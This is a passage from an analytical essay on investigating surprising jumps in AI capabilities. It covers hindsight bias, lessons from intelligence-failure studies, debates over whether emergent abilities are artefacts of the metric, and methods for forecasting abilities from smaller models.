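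Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated, early in 1972, the chances of various events on President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

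In the first experiment, hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If hindsight distorted a forecaster's memory by the same amount, someone who had given an AI ability a 10% chance would remember giving it about 18%. Her surprisal would seem to fall from 3.3 bits to 2.5.

But the true size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may be the same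 experiment.

Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports another negative result. Blank and colleagues asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed. Those who had registered their plans in advance gave much the same answers as those who had not. So writing down a prediction may do little to change how expected the result seems to the forecaster afterwards, but an investigator can still read the prediction instead of relying on anyone's feelings.

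But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of a large literature, concludes that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. It adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. One way to do this in an AI post-mortem is to write the best case that the ability would *not* appear, using only documents from before it did. If that case looks strong, the people who believed it may not have been foolish.

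### Whether they should have been surprised

Ikani and colleagues judge performance by six criteria. Three apply to the people who produce knowledge, who in AI would be researchers, forecasters and model testers. The other three apply to the people who have to act on that knowledge, such as executives and officials.

The producers' first duty is accuracy, but being wrong is not always a fault. Ikani and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who distinguished errors that analysts make despite following a sound process from errors that better collection or analysis would have prevented. Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, recalls that American intelligence analysts wrongly concluded in 1962 that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba. But in the same estimate, they advised keeping watch in case they were wrong, and American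 intelligence later found the missiles.

When forecasts are probabilities, a single event can rarely show which type of error someone made. A forecaster who gives each of ten abilities a 10% chance of arriving this year should expect about one of them to arrive. When one does, she will seem to have been wrong, though her forecasts may have been good. To find out whether they were, the investigators need many of her forecasts or a record of her reasoning.

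Producers also have to be timely. Waiting for more evidence makes it easier to be accurate, but some responses are slow. A forecast that arrives a week before a model's release may give the company time to postpone it, but is too late for a school system that needs a year to change its exams.

The last criterion for producers is that a warning should be convincing, which means clear, specific and credible. Producers should not exaggerate their confidence to persuade, as CIA director George Tenet did when he told President Bush that there was a "slam dunk case" that Iraq had banned weapons. AI companies have a particular problem with credibility because their staff often know most about what is coming, but the company may gain from predicting that its products will be powerful.

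Decision-makers cannot read everything, but they should give good warnings due attention. They should be open to claims that contradict what they believe and accept sound analysis, even if they then decide not to act on it. Ikani and colleagues allow them to reject claims from a source with known biases, but not out of laziness, denial or wishful thinking. By this standard, an official who never read an AI company's prediction was at fault, and one who weighed it and discounted it for good reasons was not, whether or not the prediction came true.

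Ikani and colleagues then list three groups of circumstances that should make a judge more or less forgiving:

- **How hard the case was.** Breaks with the past, fast events, secrecy, unreliable sources and the need for several institutions to cooperate all make a threat harder to foresee. For AI, this includes abrupt jumps in ability, unreleased models and questions that need expertise in both AI and another subject.
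- **What capacity people already had.** Many European governments had lost their Russia experts before the Ukraine crisis of 2014. A university group without access to the newest models is in a similar position, and one should expect less of it than of the company that trained them.
- **The political environment.** Elections, other crises and arguments about blame distract people. Competition between AI companies could do the same.

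A lack of capacity is not always an excuse, because people may be responsible for it. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said the agency missed the Arab uprisings because it relied on a handful of strong leaders to tell it what was happening in their countries and had been "lax in creating our own windows". A government that has the resources to test AI models but relies on the companies' descriptions of them would be making a similar mistake.

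In a 2025 article, Ikani grades warnings from full success to complete failure on three dimensions: whether analysts understood the threat, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people were receptive to it. She argues against sorting warnings into just successes and failures.

Her account of Russian interference in the 2016 American election shows why the grades can differ. American intelligence agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's computers, and she rates the analysis a full success. An FBI agent then phoned the committee to warn it, but the switchboard sent him to the help desk, and the employee he eventually reached doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee took nine months to cooperate fully. Ikani rates the communication a significant failure and the political response somewhere in the middle. The analysts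 had been right, but calling the whole episode an intelligence failure might have led to attempts to reform their work. Similarly, if an AI company's testers found an ability that its executives never heard about, the company would need to distinguish the testers' analysis from the failure to communicate it.

### Whether surprise is avoidable at all

All these criteria assume that people could sometimes have done better. Scholars of intelligence disagree about how often that is true.

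Roberta Wohlstetter studied the attack on Pearl Harbor at RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarises her theory that the Americans missed the signals amid the noise. Signals are evidence that points to what will happen, and noise is everything else. Nobody can reliably tell them apart until afterwards. In 1941, according to History News Network, warnings also pointed to the Soviet Union, the Philippines, the Dutch East Indies and, most often, the Panama Canal. Some of those warnings were right, since Japan also attacked the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Wohlstetter concluded that since nothing can provide certainty, "our plans must work without it".

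In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) blames intelligence failures mostly on leaders who dismiss warnings, as he later did in *Surprise Attack*. He expects organisational reforms to disappoint because the usual proposals, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case, are either impractical or create new problems while solving old ones. He therefore concludes that intelligence failures are inevitable.

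Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins sound more hopeful in *Predictable Surprises*, their book about disasters that surprise people who already had the information they needed to foresee them.

These positions are more compatible than they look, because Betts's claim is about failures in general. Car accidents are inevitable in any large country, but many individual accidents are avoidable. Even if Betts is right, an investigator still has to ask whether a particular surprise was avoidable.

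The attack by Hamas on Israel on 7 October 2023 looks like a strong case for Bazerman and Watkins. The political scientist James Wirtz, writing in Military Strategy Magazine, cites reports that Israeli intelligence had a copy of the attack plan at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of it. Officials did not dispute these reports, but thought Hamas was incapable of anything so ambitious. Wirtz explains this with a paradox from Michael Handel: the more audacious an operation, the less seriously the victim takes the warnings, and so the safer the operation is for the attacker. Yet Wirtz, like Betts, considers intelligence failures inevitable.

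Azar Gat offers a more pessimistic record in *Strategic Surprise*, a 2024 article for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. He lists 13 attempts in the 20th century to start or enter a war with a surprise attack, all of which succeeded. He argues that if every victim fails, differences in how biased or closed-minded the victims were cannot explain much. Attackers can wait until they expect to succeed, which makes the perfect record less damning than it looks, but Gat finds this objection weak because some attacks should still have failed.

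Neither side of that argument carries over well to AI, because no adversary is timing a model's new abilities to catch forecasters off guard. AI forecasters are better off in one respect, which is that their skill can be judged over time. A correct warning of war may lead the attacker to call off the attack, so that the warning looks like a mistake. A forecast that a model will soon be able to write good legal briefs has no such effect on the model.

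### Four questions about avoidability

None of these authors provides a ready-made test of whether a surprise was avoidable, but their arguments suggest four questions:

1. Was the evidence public, or could someone have obtained it, before the event?
2. Did it point to this outcome more than to its rivals?
3. Would acting on evidence of this kind have produced too many false alarms?
4. Did anyone draw the right conclusion from it at the time?

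The first question rules out evidence that did not exist yet. Gomez's example is the fall of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989, which began when an East German official gave muddled answers about border rules at a press conference. No intelligence service could have known what he would say, since he did not know it himself. An AI ability, by contrast, exists once training is over, and somebody with access to the model could test for it. The important questions are who had access and how much the test would have cost.

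Much of the evidence before Pearl Harbor fitted an attack on Panama or the Philippines at least as well as one on Hawaii, so it did little to identify the target. With AI, the main alternative to a new ability appearing this year is usually that little will change. Rising investment, for instance, is poor evidence that a particular ability is coming, because investment would be rising even if it weren't.

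The third question needs some arithmetic. Suppose that AI models currently fail at 200 tasks and will master 10 of them within a year. The sign under consideration is that a prominent researcher has publicly predicted success at the task within the year. In this invented example, the numbers turn out like this:

| | Model masters the task | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher predicted success | 8 | 38 | 46 |
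| No prediction | 2 | 152 | 154 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The sign comes before 80% of the successes but only 20% of the other cases, so it is four times as common when success is on the way. It passes the second question easily. But because success is rare, most of the alarms are still false, and only 8 of the 46, or about 17%, are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of success before seeing the sign are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19, and multiplying by four makes them 4 to 19.

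Whether 38 false alarms are too many depends on what people do about them. Suppose an organisation loses 20 weeks of work when it is caught unprepared, and a precaution prevents this. If the precaution takes one week, responding to all 46 alarms takes 46 weeks and saves 160. If it takes ten weeks, responding takes 460 weeks and saves 160. The time spent equals the time saved when the precaution takes about three and a half weeks. So the same evidence may have justified an extra round of testing but not a halt to a major project.

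The organisation could also wait for a second sign. Suppose this appears in 6 of the 8 real cases and 4 of the 38 false ones. Now 6 out of 10 alarms are right, but the organisation misses 4 of the 10 successes and has less time to prepare for the rest. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyses the same dilemma for an intelligence analyst, who must raise the alarm or wait until she knows more.

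People who never raise the alarm look very accurate by comparison. Eli Zeira, who ran Israeli military intelligence in 1973, imagined a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue parrot that predicts peace. After the blue parrot had been right for thousands of days, hardly anyone would believe the red one. Betts repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and said he had been wrong only twice. In the invented example, someone who said "not this year" about every task would be right 95% of the time but miss all ten successes.

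False alarms also make later warnings less credible. In May 1973, Israel's high command rated an attack more likely than it later did in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, was proved wrong. Betts reports that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, so he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. Researchers who predict an AI breakthrough too early may also struggle to persuade others the next time.

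Still, Israel took one precaution in 1973 that did not depend on a correct forecast. In early October, although military intelligence did not expect a war, the army sent a brigade to the Golan Heights, which raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat credits this reinforcement, together with an earlier move of a reserve brigade, with saving the Golan. Investigators should therefore ask about modest precautions as well as full alarms.

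The fourth question is a check on the others. If somebody used the evidence to reach the right conclusion at the time, then it was possible to reach it. But with enough forecasters, somebody will almost certainly be right by luck. If 1,000 people each picked a year at random between 2026 and 2075 for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 20 of them would pick 2026. The person who made the winning bet under Aaronson's post may have had excellent reasons, but an investigator would have to see them, along with his other predictions. If nobody was right, the conclusion may still have been possible to reach, because everyone may have neglected the same evidence.

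A surprise was probably avoidable if the answers to the first two questions are yes and the answer to the third is no. The case for this is stronger if someone reached the right conclusion for good reasons. The answers can differ between groups and between parts of the surprise. For example, Aaronson's dinner companion could not have known that a proof already existed, but some people at Anthropic knew.

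## Checking whether the jump is in the model or in the measurement

Before investigators classify an AI surprise, they should check whether the models improved as abruptly as their scores did. A score can jump from one model to the next even when the models improve steadily. In that case, people who expected steady improvement were right about the models and wrong only about how it would affect the score. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how often this happens, mostly over the examples that Wei and colleagues collected.

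### The original examples

Wei and colleagues took most of their examples from other people's papers. The models came from a few families, mainly GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table gives the scale at which the score first rose clearly above chance.

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
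| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Relating words such as "north" to positions in a text grid | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
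| MMLU exam questions, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These figures depend on which models people happened to train. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 was the first in its series to manage three-digit sums, but a 10-billion-parameter version might have managed them too. Parameter count alone also doesn't determine whether a model beats chance. Chinchilla did so on its exam topics with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same computation. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models at least twice its size did not.

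"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also warned that giving credit only for perfect answers could make many small improvements look like one sudden jump. On six BIG-bench tasks, it found that small models' loss on the correct answers was already falling with scale while their scores stayed near chance. But the paper considered this at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

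### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that most of the reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

Their argument starts from the smooth scaling laws. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or in arithmetic roughly digits. If the loss on a token is ℓ, the model gives the right token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ), so p rises smoothly as the loss falls. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the test uses exact match, a threshold metric that gives credit only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

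exact match = p^L

A continuous metric behaves differently because it reflects partial progress. Token edit distance, which is nearly continuous, is the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. On average this is about L × (1 − p). The table compares the two for answers of ten tokens.

| Probability of each token being right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
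|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 eliminates three of the five mistakes but raises the exact-match score by only 11 percentage points. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 eliminates less than one mistake but raises the score by about 55 points. Someone who watched only the exact-match score would think nearly all the learning happened at the end.

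Mistakes on different tokens aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but they find that the approximation reproduces the published curves fairly well.

Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too, because the model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the mark from zero to one. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps.

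A small test set makes the effect worse. A model with p = 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in 1,000 exactly right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. The test would need about 3,100 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one right answer. A shortage of large models also makes the effect worse. OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3 for testing, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a gradual rise between those two would look like a jump.

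Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers of four or five digits by exact match, performance jumped at the largest model. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was smooth. After adding test questions, they found that even the smallest models got more exact matches than expected by chance. Exact match also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

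They could not query most of the other models directly, so they reanalysed published BIG-bench results. Abilities emerged under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, according to labels Wei had assigned by hand. Two threshold metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The strength of this evidence depends on how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. But the benchmark often scores one task in several ways, and the other scores mostly showed no jump. The remaining 8% or so of cases appeared under other metrics. Later papers sometimes describe them as abilities that stayed emergent after a change of metric, which is a different claim.

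LaMDA's outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore tasks on which its multiple-choice grade had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities the model gives to the options.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the score jumped at a certain size. They got similar jumps from networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying a whole set correctly.

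These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created every published one. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also use the term more narrowly than Wei and colleagues, to mean a sharp, unpredictable change in the model's outputs.

A jump that comes from the metric can still matter a great deal. An accountant has little use for a sum with one wrong digit, and Lean rejects a proof with one wrong step. Tracing a jump to the scoring rule explains why the score changed suddenly, but the model may still have become useful at that point.

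### Jumps that survive a change of metric

According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought the mirage paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. In one reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University argue that scores should be plotted against training loss instead of model size.

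"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports how more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, scored on 12 tests after training on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in each language, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

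This explains how an ability can be missing from small models although loss falls smoothly. Call the threshold loss η. With a fixed amount of training data, the scaling law for a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains at any size and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability then appears only in models larger than

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Small differences in the threshold can mean large differences in the model size needed. If α were 0.1, for example, an ability whose threshold was 10% closer to L∞ would need a model nearly three times as large.

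Du and colleagues then tried continuous metrics on the two sets of exam questions. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not real progress, because a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions. On four-option questions with evenly distributed answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, which is still only the guessing level. So only a score below 0.75 shows any ability. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing level on the tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had seen a smooth improvement. This result is less certain, because Du and colleagues had to guess how the earlier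 paper scaled its Brier scores.

Loss on the correct answer can mislead in the same way. A model that learns to reply with one of four letters may raise the probability of each letter from 0.01 to 0.25. Its loss falls a lot, although it can't tell the right answer from the others. Some of the early progress that Wei and colleagues found on multiple-choice tasks could be of this kind.

The loss results are good evidence of thresholds on exam questions, but weaker evidence for the word problems, which the researchers scored only by exact match. They also show performance staying flat and then climbing, rather than jumping all at once. The 2.2 figure applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens.

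### Luck in training

Most plots of ability against scale show one model at each size. But training involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the data usually come in random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

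At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20%, 50% and 80% of runs succeed at three successive sizes, and that a successful run scores 90 and a failed one 0. The average score rises steadily from 18 to 45 to 72, but someone who trains one model of each size may well see 0, 0 and 90. The averages hide these jumps because every individual model scores either 0 or 90.

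The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the metric did not cause the split. The split appeared suddenly, with the first very successful runs at three layers. Models with a single layer failed however wide they were. So there was a real minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

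Repeating a large model's full training would cost too much, so the researchers reset the last layers of an existing model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored near zero and the other scored 25% or more. Guessing would score 25%, since MMLU questions have four options. The groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. Some of the jump on MMLU in larger models may have the same cause. That would be a real change in the model, but a much less impressive one than learning law or mathematics.

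Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. The best-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues found in small networks learning arithmetic on a fixed range of numbers. The networks first memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they suddenly began to solve the new ones too. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report something similar in a tiny model that learned to write Shakespeare letter by letter. Early in training, it abruptly went from producing fragments to producing real words, though its loss curve showed no break. They regard this as evidence against a metric effect, but one of their measures is the number of correctly spelled words. A word is correct only if every letter is, so the exact-match formula could produce some of the jump. A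 sudden change during one small model's training also doesn't show that the ability will appear suddenly as developers build larger models.

### Whether the jumps are one ability or many

In 2023, Lu and colleagues raised a different objection. They argued that many emergent abilities reduce to in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Many of the tests in Wei and colleagues' paper put such examples before the question, so a large model might do well at both Persian questions and unscrambling words because it has become good at following examples. If so, there were far fewer separate surprises than the list of abilities suggests. The jump could still be real, though, because in-context learning could itself improve abruptly with scale.

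The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. It also criticises the main dispute for being entirely about benchmark curves. It argues that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the sense Anderson gave the word in physics, which depends on whether the network has reorganised itself so that a simpler description of its workings predicts what it does. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, goes further and argues that the debates about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning all miss the nature of emergence, which he thinks lies in the way many simple units produce abilities that none of them has.

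Havlík may be right about emergence in general, but that would not explain why a particular score surprised people, so investigators need an explanation for each task. For sums with long answers, the scoring rule and the small tests seem to explain most of the jump. For exam questions there is probably a real threshold, although the models may partly be learning the format. For many other tasks on the original list, nobody has done all the relevant checks. There is also no general theory that explains these jumps. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on deep learning theory by a different Zhao, notes that a scaling law may summarise results without fully explaining them.

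### Five checks

These disputes suggest five checks for a post-mortem. The table lists them roughly in order of cost.

| Check | If the improvement now looks smooth | If it still looks abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Change the metric | The scoring rule made it look abrupt | That scoring rule was not the only cause |
| Enlarge the test set | Small models had a little of the ability, and the test was too short to reveal it | Small models probably are close to chance |
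| Vary the prompt | The first prompt hid what small models could do | The wording was probably not the cause |
| Repeat the training run | The jump was partly luck | Size makes a difference that luck does not explain |
| Look inside the model | The ability was building up before the score moved | The model itself probably reorganised abruptly |

The first check is easy to abuse, because it takes little work if someone has kept the models' outputs, and investigators can usually find some metric that makes a curve look smooth. They should choose the metric before seeing the result, work out what score a model that ignores the question would get, and ask what could improve scores besides the ability being tested. Token edit distance, for example, counts missing digits, so a model that merely learns how long the answers should be will score better without getting better at addition.

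A larger test set helps most when the score is near chance. Guessing on 100 four-option questions gives 25% on average, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a score of 28% is weak evidence of ability. With 10,000 questions the standard error is about 0.4 points, and 28% is clearly above chance. Du and colleagues left out a BIG-bench task that Wei and colleagues had used because its test set was too small. But a large test can make a trivial ability look important, and extra questions don't help if the answers were in the training data.

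Changing the prompt can move a threshold or remove it, but investigators who try many prompts and report only the best result can mistake lucky guesses for ability. A model that only guesses gets about 50 out of 100 two-option questions right. If they try 20 prompts and the guesses are unrelated from one prompt to the next, the best prompt will typically score about 59. This may have happened with GPT-3 on the word-meaning test. With several worked examples instead of one, it scored about 55% on the practice questions, slightly above chance, but Wei and colleagues note that the advantage did not hold on the official test. Investigators who stop after two or three prompts make the opposite mistake, and could have missed GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning.

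To repeat a run, the investigators need the developer's help or a smaller copy of the experiment. A few repetitions may not be enough. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all fail, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The investigators should plot every run separately, since an average can hide two distinct groups of results. They also shouldn't assume that a tiny change is harmless. Havlík cites a 2021 experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one starting parameter by about one part in ten billion could affect the result as much as starting again from new random values. But small models may depend more on luck than large ones, so two groups of runs in a small experiment don't prove that the original jump was luck.

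Researchers can look inside the model using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. Following a proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* suggests asking whether some compact mechanism tracks the ability, whether interfering with it changes the behaviour, and whether its state predicts the behaviour without the details of the parameters. Researchers have begun to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 abilities Wei listed have not been examined this way.

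The second question is especially important because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that extracted facts about grammar from a model's internal activity, and cautions researchers about what they conclude from such findings. Timing can also mislead. In the grokking studies that Hong and Hong summarise, internal structures formed gradually while accuracy on new examples stayed flat, and accuracy jumped only once those structures were stable. So a model's abilities can change suddenly while its internals change smoothly, even when the metric is not at fault.

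## Checking whether smaller models gave warning

Before an AI ability jumps, people can see only the part of the curve that comes from earlier models' results. A better metric may later show a smooth rise instead of a jump, but that doesn't prove that anyone could have extended the early part of the curve correctly. So after checking the measurement, investigators still need to find out what a forecaster could have predicted from the smaller models.

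### Smooth afterwards, uncertain beforehand

In their account of the mirage debate, van Duijn and colleagues write that the measures underlying the jumps follow a "smooth, predictable power law". Anyone can check afterwards whether a curve is smooth, but it was predictable only if somebody could have worked out the later points from the earlier ones.

The table gives invented scores on two tasks for six models, each with ten times the training computation of the one before.

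| Training computation | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.83% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 5.0% |

Both curves are smooth and have the same S shape, but A levels off near 100% and B at 5%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the third model would get about ten right on task A and eight on task B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A forecaster who had only the first three models' scores could not tell on which task the fifth model would succeed half the time and on which it would nearly always fail.

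Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers could predict a model's loss very well but its particular abilities badly. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season's average. Each task is such a small part of what the loss averages over that its score can change quickly without disturbing the average.

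In one of Ganguli and colleagues' examples, a Google model that writes computer programs improved very little as its size grew a hundredfold. When its size then roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that worked rose from 6% to 13%. GPT-3 began to do three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, where it got 8% of answers right, and it got 80% right at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues thought the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities was itself a source of trouble. Companies can justify spending a lot on a larger model because they can predict its loss, but they don't know what abilities they will get for the money.

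Forecasters predict the weather quite well a few days ahead because they measure the right things. Since 2022, researchers have looked for the right things to measure in language models.

### Forecasts from smaller models

The best-known forecast was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss very accurately shortly after training began. It used the same kind of scaling law as before, fitted to smaller runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

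OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs, from models with at most a thousandth of the computation. It registered these predictions before training finished. Instead of extending the ordinary score, it had the smaller models attempt each problem many times and averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that worked. The average followed an approximate power law:

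−average(log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is the training computation, and α and k are positive constants. On a logarithmic scale, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts for as much as going from one in ten to success every time. Small models' rare successes therefore become useful evidence, where an ordinary score would just record failure.

OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and showed the result for the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also left out the 15 hardest problems, because it needed a pass rate to work with, which meant every model in the analysis had to solve each problem at least once in a large number of attempts. So the method can forecast how an ability will grow only once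 small models show a trace of it.

A clear trend across smaller models can also mislead. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, turned up one called Hindsight Neglect. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and regardless of how the bet turned out. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, which suggested that a larger model would do even worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

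If small models show no trace of an ability, a forecaster can try to produce one. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on the task itself, which is called fine-tuning. This allowed weaker models to beat chance, and with more examples, still weaker ones could do it. Snell and colleagues described the pattern with the formula

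E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where E is the training loss at which models start to beat chance, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants that they fitted to the results. (This C is not computation.) They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. That gave the threshold for a model with no fine-tuning at all.

They fitted the formula to versions of an open model, OpenLLaMA, with 3 billion parameters, and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the real one. They then used only earlier and weaker versions, to see how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU, it succeeded when the ability needed up to 4.3 times as much computation as the models used for the forecast. The limit was 3.9 times for school mathematics problems,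 2.3 times for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times for common-sense questions.

An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for Meta's Llama 2, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters and solved 0.16% of the problems in a hard programming test called APPS. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check this with. The gap between 70 and 325 billion parameters corresponds to about 0.15 nats. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would change the predicted size by nearly a factor of three, though many of their errors were much smaller.

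A cheaper approach uses models that other people have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks. Three underlying measures accounted for about 97% of the variation, and one of them, a kind of general ability, for nearly 80%. They then predicted the score on a new task with

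log(score / (1 − score)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

where the S terms are a model's three measures and the other letters are constants. They fitted the constants on weaker models, 47 of them in the standard version of the test, and checked the predictions on stronger ones.

Four of the tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models plotted, the jumps turned out to be steep but smooth S-curves, and Ruan and colleagues could often use models that scored only slightly better than chance to predict where the rise would come. They also used much weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent on tasks with many steps. They published their formulas in advance, in May 2024, and by September had tested them successfully on 20 newer models.

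But the formula uses a model's scores on other tests, which nobody has for a model that doesn't exist yet. A forecaster would first have to predict the S terms. This is possible within one family of models, where they rise steadily with the logarithm of computation, but developers of the next family may get more or less out of the same computation. Ruan and colleagues have mainly shown that a specific ability is rarely surprising once you know how good the model is at other things.

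### Why many scores resist prediction

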